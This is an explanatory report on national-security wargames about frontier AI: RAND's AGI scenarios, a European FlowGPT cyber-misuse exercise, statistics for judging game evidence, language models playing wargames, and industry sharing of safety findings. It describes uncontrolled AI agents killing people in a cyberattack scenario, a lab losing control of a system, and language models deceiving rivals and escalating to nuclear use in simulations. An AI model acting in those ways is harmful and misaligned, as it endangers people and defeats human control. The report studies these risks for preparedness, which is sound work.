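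Finally, the institute writes a report and decides how much to make public. RAND's report on Robot Insurgency gives the number and type of players in each run without naming them. It also lists the donors, including Good Ventures, which has funded CAIS too. A careful report separates what the players said from what the organisers infer from it.

### Three cabinets and a model called FlowGPT

RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, ran the same tabletop exercise with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 1, 2026) reports the results. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet. The organisers based the exercise on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. It was partly a teaching game, meant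 to help officials deal practically with emerging AI risks, but the organisers also used it to find gaps in governments' preparations.

They used RAND's "Day After" method, which dates from the early 1990s. RAND first used it in a study for the US Air Force on how America should respond to the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. Teams of players faced scenarios in which someone had used a nuclear weapon. *“The Day After...” Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) summarised the findings. The name refers to the day after a disaster, but the method is also meant to make players think about the day before, when they could still have prepared.

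RAND soon applied the method to computer attacks. Between January and June 1995, it ran an exercise about a future conflict between Iran and the United States six times (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, *Strategic Information Warfare*, 1996). Senior security officials played alongside people from telecommunications and information systems companies. The participants broadly agreed that someone in the president's executive office should lead the government's response to such attacks. They also tended to find the problem more serious the longer they worked on it.

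In the 2026 European exercise, FlowGPT was a fictional frontier model whose developer had the government's public support and funding. In the first turn, criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, an open-weight competitor appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards. The cabinet had some influence over FlowGPT's developer, but it had nobody to pressure over the competitor, which was already on thousands of private computers.

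Officials spent a good deal of time debating how fast and widespread the attacks would have to be to count as a national crisis, which delayed their response. They also found it awkward to confront FlowGPT's developer, because acting against the company would mean admitting that the government had overseen it badly and would damage a business in which the state had invested money and prestige. They had no reliable way to judge the model's risks themselves, so they had to use the developer's assessment, which might be biased.

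The open-weight model made monitoring and safeguards much harder to apply. The officials' proposals for protecting critical infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the AI model to staging simulated attacks on important systems. They disagreed about whether to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. They saw that a crisis brings attention and money, which a government could use to build lasting defences.

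Shamir and colleagues drew six priorities from the three sessions. Governments should agree in advance on what turns an AI incident into a national crisis, and review how exposed their infrastructure is to AI-enabled attacks. They need their own technical experts to evaluate models, and regular ways of getting information from developers, using public funding and purchasing as leverage. They should prepare specific advice for the organisations most at risk, because players found it more useful than a broad public warning or silence. International arrangements must also be in place before a crisis, because negotiations during the sessions were too slow.

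The finding about crisis thresholds is perhaps the most interesting of these. Officials in all three countries got stuck on choosing a label, even though nothing forced them to settle on one before they acted. The call for independent evaluation is less surprising, because the scenario gave the cabinet none and because AISI, one of the organisers, exists to provide it. The recommendation may well be right, but the evidence for it would be stronger if some groups had played with an independent evaluation and had handled the crisis better.

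The organisers could also vary the time between turns. If the second turn took place four months after the first, roughly GLM-5.2's lag in cyber ability, they could see whether a cabinet used the delay to repair its most vulnerable systems.

### RAND's American exercises on AGI

RAND has used the same method much more often in the United States. By October 2025 its team had run 52 games using nine scenarios, according to Girven, a member of the team. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders were among the players. He counts more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per two-hour game. He says the aim is preparedness, not predicting the future.

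The players usually form a fictional meeting of the president's most senior security advisers. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, an expert briefs the group, and the players recommend a course of action to the president. RAND has published separate reports on several scenarios, including these three:

| Scenario | Report published | Runs | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | October 14, 2025 | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then a US company says it has got there and asks for government support |
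| Robot Insurgency | October 22, 2025 | 4 | A cyberattack of unknown origin kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out |
| Viral Uplift | April 6, 2026 | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons |

Robot Insurgency shows most clearly what a game can add to a list of opinions. RAND ran it over two months from spring 2025, with 50 players in total, including 17 current or former government officials. In the first turn, the players didn't know who had attacked, and the responses they preferred for each possible attacker were incompatible. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for trouble around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was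 a runaway AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks.

Players therefore wanted the government to become much faster at tracing AI-enabled attacks. They also looked for measures that would make sense no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over. All four groups wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but doubted that the government could do so selectively.

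In the second turn, every group wanted to fight the AI agents, though no one knew how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In two groups, players also discussed what to tell the public, without reaching agreement. Some thought civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

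RAND's finding depended heavily on the design of its game. In the Naval War College's game, Schneider and colleagues told players who was behind every attack, which they acknowledged was unrealistic. This let them compare responses to a hostile state with responses to an extremist group. But their game could not have produced the same finding as RAND's, because players who already know who the attacker is have no reason to ask for better ways to identify them.

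*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes players who disagreed about values as well as facts. Those who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity would accept a smaller lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Both sides needed to know whether a company's claim to have reached AGI was true, and what it meant by the term. A good third-party assessment could answer at least part of that, but the president would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

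Viral Uplift involved 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players disagreed over whether AI transforms biological threats or merely adds to them, and whether governments should restrict models or concentrate on dangerous people. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is encouraging in one way, because early warning would help against any new virus, whether or not AI was involved.

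RAND plans to repeat some scenarios with changes. It may let players trace the attacker quickly, to see whether they do better, or give them a finished plan to criticise. These runs would begin to test proposals that came out of the earlier games.

### When company staff play

The four Robot Insurgency groups consisted of current and former officials and analysts from research organisations. They concluded that the government might need help from AI companies, but no participant could say on a company's behalf what help it would give, or how soon. Company staff can provide that information if they are included in a game.

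The Naval War College's game on July 10 and 11, 2017, is a well-documented example, though its subject was cyberattacks rather than AI. About 125 people took part, including senior leaders from companies that run critical infrastructure, local and state officials, and federal representatives. The attacker was a fictional state that wanted embargoed resources on the first day, and a fictional extremist group that needed money and wanted to spread fear on the second. The attacks ranged from purely digital disruption to an incident with nuclear effects.

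The company leaders mostly preferred to repair their own networks, and looked to the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI for information about threats. After physical damage or deaths, they turned first to local emergency services and state resources such as the National Guard. They wanted the military mainly to deter attackers and disrupt them before an attack. Attacks on civilian nuclear sites and on sectors that many others depend on, such as energy and communications, were the most likely to become national security incidents.

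Schneider and colleagues warn that a game captures one moment with a small group of players. AI companies might also behave differently from power companies, which have dealt with regulators for decades. Still, given this result, a game about a stolen model could usefully explore whether the developer would want the government's help or only its intelligence.

Mixed groups can produce ideas that neither side would have had alone. ACC Docket's *How Cyber Wargames Help Businesses and the US Government Protect National Security* describes a game in which a company's security chief thought of a way to handle supply-chain risks with the government, but didn't know whether it was legal. A lawyer suggested a national security law that might allow it, and the government players eagerly took up the idea. The organisers had to check afterwards whether it would work.

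A wargame may put a company in the same room as its competitors, customers and suppliers, as Lucas points out in *Thoughts*, a commentary on an AI exercise by the US cybersecurity agency. An engineer from one AI company may not want to reveal how it would respond to a theft in front of a rival and the Pentagon, a possible customer. The organisers could ask staff to play an invented company, or swap roles so that an official runs the company and the engineer advises the president. In Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to build advanced AI, players act as developers and states. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played over four years.

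Another nonprofit, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), brought people from industry, academia and think tanks into a game about a frontier AI company. In IST's *Responding to the Unknown*, players first received ambiguous intelligence that the company might have lost control of an AI system. Signs of foreign interference followed, then weaknesses in infrastructure and the possible discovery of AGI. So many developments probably held the players' attention, but if the players called in the military, an observer would struggle to tell which of the four had persuaded them.

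### What is public about FSI's wargames

FSI lists closed-door wargames among the ways it explains the benefits and risks of frontier AI to national security officials. That purpose could cover teaching, exploration and testing plans. The May preview of its website offered officials "scenario work", an even vaguer term that could mean a full wargame or an afternoon's discussion.

E. D. McGrady, a fellow at the Frontier Security Institute (FSI), is a professional wargame designer and an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to FSI, he has run crisis exercises for the White House and won the Perla Award, which it calls the highest honour in wargaming. But McGrady is an adviser, and a regular programme would also need staff to write scenarios, recruit players and analyse notes. George Mason University might be able to help. FSI chose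 one of the university's schools as a partner for its policymakers' course, and that school also runs the Schar Strategic Gaming Project, although neither FSI nor the school has announced any joint games.

FSI had not publicly reported a game by early December 2026. It may have held some in private, which would be normal for an institute that advertises closed-door work. It could still publish each game's date, question, funder and adjudication method, and the number and type of players, without revealing what anyone said.

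FSI's choice of players will matter at least as much as its choice of designer. Its leaders and fellows could fill most of the government roles, but apparently not the company roles. Unless FSI recruits people who have worked at a frontier AI company, a former official will have to play the chief executive and guess when the company would contact the government.

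## Judging what a wargame shows

When an institute reports that every group in its wargame reached the same conclusion, an official has to decide how much weight to give that. Wargame designers have long disagreed about this. Some value a game mainly for what players learn by making decisions, even if nobody can repeat it. Others want games run more like experiments, many times and with one deliberate change at a time.

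### What players learn by deciding

Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, argue that a game affects people as a story does, but more strongly, because players have to act inside the story, for example by making a president's decisions, and face the consequences. They say the experience prepares leaders for the stress and confusion of a crisis, even one quite different from the game. McGrady is now an FSI fellow.

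Perla and McGrady acknowledge that their evidence is mixed. The US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s helped train the commanders who won the war in the Pacific. But a game that the Federal Emergency Management Agency played in July 2004 did not seem to help it respond to Hurricane Katrina the following year. Perla and McGrady also recount how President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a novel about biological terrorism, which reportedly affected him more than his official briefings had. The White House ran a wargame on the subject in March 1998. Clinton called a special cabinet meeting that April and then asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism.

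A false story can move people as much as a true one. Clinton seems to have seen this problem, because he asked intelligence experts to assess the novel's credibility. Perla and McGrady also warn that games can plant false beliefs. A game that changes an official's mind is powerful, but the official still needs other evidence that the new belief is right.

In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006), who chaired the Naval War College's wargaming department, calls the knowledge from games "indicative". A game can suggest what might happen and which causes might matter, but it can't prove or predict anything. Games can still help where more exact methods fail. Analysts can calculate the odds of finding a submarine in a patch of ocean, but not how a government would react if an AI company lost control of a model, because they don't know which factors matter or what the people in charge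 would believe.

Even so, a single game can sometimes settle a question. In one that Rubel describes, a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help after a disaster rather than wait for it. In another, the players found that none of the military services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. A game about a stolen AI model might show that nobody at the company knows which agency to call at night. One game is enough in such cases because somebody can check the fact afterwards, whereas nobody can check how officials would behave in a crisis that hasn't happened.

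Rubel also doesn't count an event as a wargame if its only data are the participants' remarks. Insiders call such an event a BOGSAT, for "bunch of guys sitting around a table". Most of RAND's published AI exercises would fail Rubel's test. They can still be useful, but they provide evidence of what informed people recommend, which may differ from what those people would do.

### Games as experiments

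Reddie (2024), a political scientist, lists the main weaknesses of traditional wargames as a source of evidence: they are hard to repeat, the players are a biased sample, and umpires and sponsors can influence the results. Organisers often collect data as an afterthought and keep both the data and the game's design to themselves. In *Next-generation wargames* (2018), Reddie and his colleagues proposed using cheap online games to gather decisions from many people, so that other researchers could repeat the work and analyse the results statistically.

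*Wargaming Cyber Security* (Schechter, 2020) mentions an experimental game about cyberattacks and nuclear weapons that Schechter designed with Schneider and others, and that people have played around the world. The designers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that worked against the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether the team's own system was vulnerable. If many teams with the weapon act differently from many teams without it, the weapon is probably the reason, whereas a team's behavior in a single game might be due to one forceful player.

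*Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) recommends games for studying rare events and decisions that outsiders can't easily observe. A crisis over a stolen or uncontrolled frontier model would be rare, and outsiders would struggle to observe the decisions made during it.

The strongest objection to experimental control is that it makes games less realistic. A game that hundreds of people can play has to be short and simple, and few of the players will ever advise a president. The researchers may only measure precisely how students behave in an artificial world. Perla and McGrady add that nobody can replicate a face-to-face game the way an analyst reruns a computer simulation, because the players create much of the story as they talk.

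Experimenters can reasonably reply that a game with senior officials is artificial too, and that unless someone repeats it, readers can't separate the effect of the scenario from the effect of the particular players. Researchers can also run the same game with officials and with students to see whether the results differ.

The choice of method should depend on the question. A cabinet that wants to rehearse needs its own members to take part, and one good session may be worthwhile. An institute that claims independent model evaluations lead to faster decisions needs many sessions, some with an evaluation and some without. In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023), Reddie himself favours combining the two approaches. Expert games are good for finding which question to ask, and experiments can then test the answer.

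### How games go wrong

*Wargame Pathologies*, a 2004 study by the naval research centre CNA and the Naval War College, examines how professional games fail. A game can go wrong in almost any of its parts, including the scenario, data, rules, players and analysis.

The assumptions in a wargame's scenario can determine its conclusion. In June 2001, former governors, senior health officials and others played Dark Winter, a game about a smallpox attack on the United States, with former senator Sam Nunn playing the president. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten more, so a single case would lead to 10,000 new infections in the fourth round. If each person infected three others instead, that round would contain 81. The players couldn't stop the epidemic, and Nunn later told Congress that the game had convinced him the country was unprepared.

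He may have been right, but the game could hardly have led him to any other conclusion. Perla and McGrady cite it as a case of "just getting it wrong", although they note that too low a rate could have misled players in the other direction. They suggest that a smaller outbreak among pregnant women, or one or two unexplained cases, could have put the players under similar stress without exaggerating the disease. Designers of AI games make similar choices when they decide how fast rogue agents spread or whether anyone can shut them down.

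Players may also lack the authority of the people they portray. In 2000 the Naval War College's Global War Game began on the brink of war, and American commanders had to act fast to avoid terrible losses. A small group of subject experts stood in for the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, they made quick, aggressive decisions, and the commanders struck first and won easily. The official report praised the computer networks that had made this speed possible. Rubel, who watched the game, considered that conclusion invalid because the simulated leadership was so unrealistic. In an AI game, an analyst playing a chief executive can agree within two minutes to switch off a model that earns billions of dollars, without having to answer to a board, customers and investors as a real chief executive would.

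Umpires can decide the result, sometimes for good reasons. Rubel says that in many games the organisers need a certain situation to arise by a certain turn, so they invent events that would lead to it. This is harmless if the purpose is to see how players handle the situation, but misleading if the report then treats the situation as something the players caused. The best-known dispute concerns Millennium Challenge, a huge American exercise in 2002. Paul Van Riper, a retired general commanding the enemy side, sank much of the US fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do next. They had a reason to continue, because troops were waiting to train, but a later American victory could no longer show that the new methods worked.

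Fixed rules and dice don't remove the problem. In a class game that Rubel describes, a small force crippled a much larger fleet because it rolled a one or a two on a ten-sided die about five times in a row. The chance of five such rolls is (0.2)^5, or about three in 10,000. If the game is never repeated, readers may mistake this luck for a lesson about ships.

Umpires in games about cyberattacks often lack good data. *Pathologies of Obfuscation*, an Atlantic Council paper by Kollars and Schechter, describes how companies and agencies keep what they know about cyber weapons to themselves, so umpires may have to make up effects on the spot. The technology also changes between runs. By the time the Naval War College repeated its infrastructure game in 2019, two years after the first run, the financial sector had moved rapidly towards cloud computing. AI changes even faster, and a game written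 in April 2026 on the assumption that models could take over only weakly defended networks would have needed new rules by December.

Sponsors cause trouble both before and after a game. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese fleet's staff wargamed their plan. A lucky die roll let American bombers sink a Japanese carrier, and the umpires put it back in the game. Rubel defends the umpires because bombers of that type rarely hit ships, though historians often cite the decision as proof of Japanese arrogance. He is more troubled by the planners' response when somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese force during its attack on Midway. They seem to have ignored the question. Their plan depended on surprise, and they had no time to write another. In the real battle, American carriers did ambush the force, and Japan lost four carriers.

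### What Congress's auditors found

*Defense Analysis* (GAO, 2023), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a wargame that an aerospace contractor ran for a military command. Officers at the command suspected that the contractor was using the game to suggest buying systems that it also sold.

GAO reviewed wargames from fiscal years 2017 to 2021 and interviewed people who ran them inside and outside the Pentagon. Both groups said games are to some degree vulnerable to bias, such as unrealistic assumptions or a design that makes one conclusion likely. A military office may want to avoid embarrassment, and a contractor may want the next contract. Federally funded research and development centers have some protection because they can refuse work if a sponsor compromises their objectivity. Naval War College staff told GAO they could resist pressure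 because they did not report to the officers who sponsored their games.

Officials also told GAO that nobody should use a single wargame to justify a major decision. They wanted games to be part of a series, alongside field exercises, computer modelling and other research. Gordon, in *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*, quotes similar advice from Becca Wasser, who ran the gaming laboratory at the Center for a New American Security. She added that two participants may take different lessons from the same game.

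The Pentagon made it hard to follow this advice. It had a central repository for wargame reports, but most sponsors did not have to contribute, and some of the military's own wargaming officials didn't know it existed. The Army, the Navy and other organisations kept data in separate systems, so an officer planning a game might never learn that someone had already run a similar one. GAO also found ten guides to good practice in use. They shared 13 principles, which suggests that the Pentagon's designers broadly agreed on what made a good game, but no office checked whether their games met that standard.

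GAO made ten recommendations in April 2023, and the Pentagon agreed with all of them. More than two years later, it had carried out three. GAO reported that the Navy, Air Force and Space Force had set standards for training or qualifying their wargamers. Similar recommendations for the Army and Marine Corps were still open, as were all five for the department as a whole, including those on sharing data, keeping a calendar of planned games and assessing the risks of outside providers. As of December 2025, the Pentagon had given GAO no update on any of those five.

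Better training should improve individual games. The open recommendations matter more for judging the evidence, because a reader who sees one striking result can't tell whether similar games ended differently.

### How much three games can prove

Suppose an institute runs the same game three times and each group refuses to shut down a dangerous model. If the games are independent, the same arithmetic applies as for repeated runs of a model test. Three refusals show, with 95% confidence, only that at least about 37% of similar groups would refuse, because 0.37³ is roughly 0.05. The true rate could still be below half or close to 100%.

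When a group makes a decision together, each game counts once, however many people play. The European exercise about the fictional FlowGPT model involved 15 to 20 officials in each of three countries, so at least 45 people, and all three groups had trouble deciding when attacks became a national crisis. If 45 independent people had each shown the same difficulty, the lower limit would be about 94%. But the officials in each room heard the same arguments and produced one discussion, which a single persuasive person might have steered.

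| Games, all ending alike | Lowest true rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) | An exercise with that many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | George Mason University's Arctic game |
| 3 | 37% | The European FlowGPT exercise |
| 4 | 47% | RAND's Robot Insurgency |
| 10 | 74% | RAND's Viral Uplift |

Even these limits overstate what the games can show, because the same organisers usually write the scenario, brief the players and interpret the notes. Ten games may provide little more evidence than one if the facilitator steers every group towards the same answer.

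Organisers can get more information from the same players by asking each of them privately for a decision before the discussion starts. The answers will still resemble each other somewhat, because colleagues share habits and training. Statisticians measure this resemblance with ρ, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). For groups of *m* people, *n* answers give about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 45 players in groups of 15 and a ρ of 0.2, that is about 12 independent answers. If all 45 players agreed, the lower limit would rise from 37% to about 78%.

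Organisers can also mislead themselves by choosing their findings after the games. If they look for 20 possible reactions, and each has a one in two chance of appearing in any given game, then a particular reaction has a one in eight chance of appearing in all three games. By luck alone, the organisers should expect two or three reactions to appear in every game, with a 93% chance of at least one. Real reactions aren't coin tosses, but organisers who report what every group had in common need to mention how many things they looked for.

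Comparing two versions of a game takes still more runs. Suppose three groups receive an independent evaluation of the model and all act quickly, while three groups without one all act slowly. This is the clearest result six games could give, but if the evaluation made no difference, three fast groups and three slow ones would still fall into this pattern by chance one time in 20. If the evaluation raised the share of fast groups from 30% to 70%, the organisers would need about 24 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance. The total of 48 games is nearly as many as RAND had run across all nine of its AGI scenarios by October 2025.

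Few sponsors will pay for multiple games if each one is large. Most awards from the Pentagon's special wargaming fund were between $200,000 and $500,000. Two-hour games are much cheaper, which is a good reason to keep at least some games short.

Rubel would object to much of this counting. He describes a large military organisation that gave more weight to a result the more often it appeared in different games. The system mostly recorded the comments of senior experts, and since organisers kept inviting the same people, it counted the same opinions repeatedly. Games also have different purposes. Two games might both end with the loss of the same type of ship, but in one the umpires might have sunk the ships just to see how headquarters handled the reports.

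These objections are decisive against adding up unrelated games. They are weaker against repeated runs of one design with fresh players, but one still applies. People take risks in games that they wouldn't take in life, partly because nobody dies and players face no consequences after the last turn. The 37% is a limit on how groups behave in that game, and no number of runs can establish that officials would behave the same way in a real crisis.

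### Language models as players

Language models are an obvious way around the shortage of players, because they are cheap and a researcher can run the same game with them hundreds of times. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* criticizes traditional games as costly and opaque, and argues that AI would bring more varied ideas into foreign policy.

The early experiments are now mainly of historical interest. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models in simulations of eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight countries and chose from 27 kinds of action, from peaceful ones to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated in some runs, often unpredictably, and a few runs ended in nuclear war. The study had no human players, so it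 could not show whether people would have done better. Another language model described the consequences of each move, which added a source of error.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, working in teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models such as GPT-4 play the same crisis. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive. When the researchers had a model write out a discussion between team members, the imaginary players agreed with each other far too easily. Describing those players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions. This is a serious fault in a substitute for human players, because personalities are one of the main reasons to use people.

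Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what their opponents believed. None chose to give in or withdraw, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Deadlines mattered a great deal, and GPT-5.2 in particular escalated much more readily as a known deadline approached.

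If the 21 games were independent, nuclear use in 20 of them would put the true rate above about 79%. But that figure applies only to these models, with these instructions and this list of possible moves. A claim about frontier models in general would rest on a sample of three models, all of which now have more capable successors. The games provide no sample for a claim about human leaders. Payne argues that such simulations can be a powerful tool if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

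*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame held by George Mason University's National Security Institute in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced a Russian government played by what Wolfe calls "off-the-shelf ChatGPT 4.0", which was already an old model. In the scenario, Russia anchored a drilling platform under military escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

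In each of the game's five turns, each country first submitted its own priorities, and then the group had 30 minutes to reach a majority decision. If the group failed to reach one, NATO took no joint action that turn. The model received the same scenario and a long set of instructions. These assigned weights to Russian institutions, with the largest going to Putin's regime, and set a penalty for escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. A human supervisor checked the model's moves only for obvious errors.

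The model was a demanding opponent. When Norway tried to board the platform, it sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage and began deniable underwater operations. The attachés split over whether to keep pressing or hold back. They and four outside experts on Russia who reviewed the game afterwards found much of the model's behaviour realistic.

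The experts also thought the model was too calm. It never made a nuclear threat, while they expected more volatility and brinkmanship from Moscow. The model also got facts wrong. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export there, and it justified a "safety zone" with a maritime treaty that does not provide for one. The Latvian attaché noticed. The designers had left Russia's military intelligence service out of the instructions.

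Wolfe concludes that a model can put realistic pressure on human players, and the game supports this. She also says the model forced the sort of dilemmas that a human team would produce, but no human team played Russia for comparison. Her finding that the model preferred pressure short of war is weaker still, because the instructions penalised escalation. Wolfe recognises that the penalty rewarded caution, and that it is inherently difficult to check whether such behaviour is accurate.

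Payne's models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, while the George Mason model never threatened to. The difference probably reflects the scenarios, instructions and models more than Russia or nuclear war. A designer can make the same mistake with an AI player as the designers of Dark Winter made with smallpox, and then repeat it in a thousand games. In a better test, a human team would play Russia in half the games and a model in the other half, and experts would rate the moves without knowing who made them.

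### Questions to put to a game report

An official with ten minutes and a wargame report could ask these questions:

- **Could the game have ended differently?** If one assumption made the result inevitable, the report is really about that assumption.
- **How many games were there?** The organisers should count every run, including any they abandoned or left out.
- **Had anyone done the job they were playing?** This matters most for roles with the power to say yes or no.
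- **Which events did the umpires impose?** Only the remaining events can show what the players' decisions caused.
- **What did the organisers expect to find?** A finding that contradicts a written prediction is more persuasive than one that confirms the sponsor's policy.
- **Who paid, and what do they sell or campaign for?** It also helps to know whether the sponsor could change the text.
- **What did the players do, as opposed to say?** A plan that a player had to carry out against an opponent is better evidence than a recommendation.
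- **What else points the same way?** A test, a field exercise or a real incident can support a game, but a similar game by the same team adds less.

Rubel suggests going further with a method borrowed from the military theorist Clausewitz. The reader establishes what happened, traces it back to the decisions and rulings that caused it, and judges whether those were sensible. This is possible only if the organisers publish enough of the record.

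Closed games make that harder, but secrecy seldom has to cover everything. The Marine Corps announced that it would publish unclassified versions of its main wargame reports within 90 days of each game. *Playing the Future* (Curry, 2026) recommends describing cyber weapons on cards that list features such as intended effect, chance of detection and risk of escalation. Designers can write these cards at a low level of classification because experts usually know whether an attack is possible, and the secret is whether a particular country has the weapon ready and would use it. An institute could describe a fictional AI model in the same way and publish the cards.

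The sponsor of a closed game could also release a log of the umpires' rulings that omits names and technical details and marks which events the umpires had planned in advance. It could report how many groups chose each broad option, as long as the options aren't secret. Before the first game, it could leave its predictions and list of planned measurements with an outside body, which would later confirm whether the report had followed them. Researchers at the Hoover Institution are building an open archive of wargames and their data, which could hold whatever the sponsor can release.

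Some material should stay confidential. A detailed record of how officials argued could show an enemy where an alliance is likely to split, and players will stop speaking frankly if they expect their words to be published. A company that took part may also have revealed weaknesses in its security. If the sponsor can't release the evidence for a finding, it could let two or three reviewers with security clearances from outside the project read the full record and publish a short statement on whether it supports the finding.

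## Pooling companies' findings and holding closed meetings

AI companies test their own models far more than any outside institute can, and they see how customers use them. But each company sees only its own customers. Suppose three companies each notice someone asking a few odd questions about storing a toxin. None of the conversations looks alarming alone, but someone who compared the three reports might see one group splitting its questions between chatbots to avoid notice.

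The Frontier Security Institute offered in its May preview to do this sort of comparison, under the name "Lab Distillation". It would pool rival companies' findings without their names and brief federal officials. FSI did not set out a procedure there, but the service would need roughly these steps:

| Step | What the institute sees | What rival companies see | What officials see |
|---|---|---|---|
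| 1. The institute sends every company the same question | The question | The question | The question, if they helped to write it |
| 2. Each company answers separately | The answer and the company's name | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3. The institute removes names and telltale details | Both versions | Nothing | Nothing |
| 4. Each company checks the entry based on its own answer | Any corrections | Nothing | Nothing |
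| 5. The institute combines the entries and briefs officials | Everything | Nothing, unless it shares the summary | The combined findings |
| 6. Officials send questions back through the institute | Whom each question concerns | Nothing | The reply, and the name if the company agrees |

The companies have to answer the same question, or the institute will have little to combine. Even then, test scores are harder to pool than incidents and methods of attack, because companies run their tests differently. The institute is the only party that sees everything, so a hacker, a careless employee or a court order could undo the anonymity.

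### Does antitrust law stop companies from sharing?

FSI gave antitrust law as its first reason why the government needs such a service, but it overstated the restriction when it described the companies as "labs that cannot legally exchange findings".

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that tell each other their prices, costs or launch dates can use the information to compete less, and courts have punished some for doing so. But a company that learns from a rival about a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, can repair its own safeguards and gets no help in fixing prices. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman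 (2026), a GovAI researcher who once directed the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, treats the statement as a useful precedent for AI.

The legal risk is greater when a safety finding also reveals commercial information. Suppose a company warns its rivals that its next model, due in March, can help design viruses. The rivals also learn a launch date and something about the product. If they all agree to hold back similar models until June, they have agreed to restrict supply, and good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering.

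An unlawful exchange is still unlawful if it goes through a go-between. In 2013 a federal court found that Apple had organised a conspiracy among book publishers to raise e-book prices, although each publisher had signed its own contract with Apple. FSI's plan is safer because the combined findings would go to officials. The risk would rise if FSI also sent the findings back to the companies, although that would help the companies most.

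Rival companies were already sharing information, which is the best evidence against FSI's premise. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about AI risks. It covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. A member could use a jailbreak reported by a rival to improve its own safeguards or tests, but not to plan a competing product.

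By February 2026, three months before FSI's preview, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* credits the exchange with helping members make their models safer. It gives no count of items and no example of a repair, so outsiders cannot tell whether members share their worst problems or only the convenient ones. The exchange excludes xAI and other non-members, though the Forum plans to let some in. In May the Forum was still exploring how to share with government, so FSI could still have had something to add.

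FSI's second reason was that companies cannot speak publicly about competitors' abilities or about threats that their own systems reveal, but they sometimes do. Anthropic itself announced the dangers of Claude Mythos Preview and later published tests of a Chinese rival's model. Still, a company has little to gain from publicising a weakness that nobody else has noticed, so there is probably a good deal that companies would tell officials only in private.

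### The 2015 law and what it leaves out

Since 2015, the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act has given extra legal protection to companies that share information about cyberattacks. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley, lists protection from lawsuits and antitrust claims, confidentiality, and limits on regulators' use of the information. The act covers "cyber threat indicators", meaning signs of an attack or a weakness, and defensive measures such as patches.

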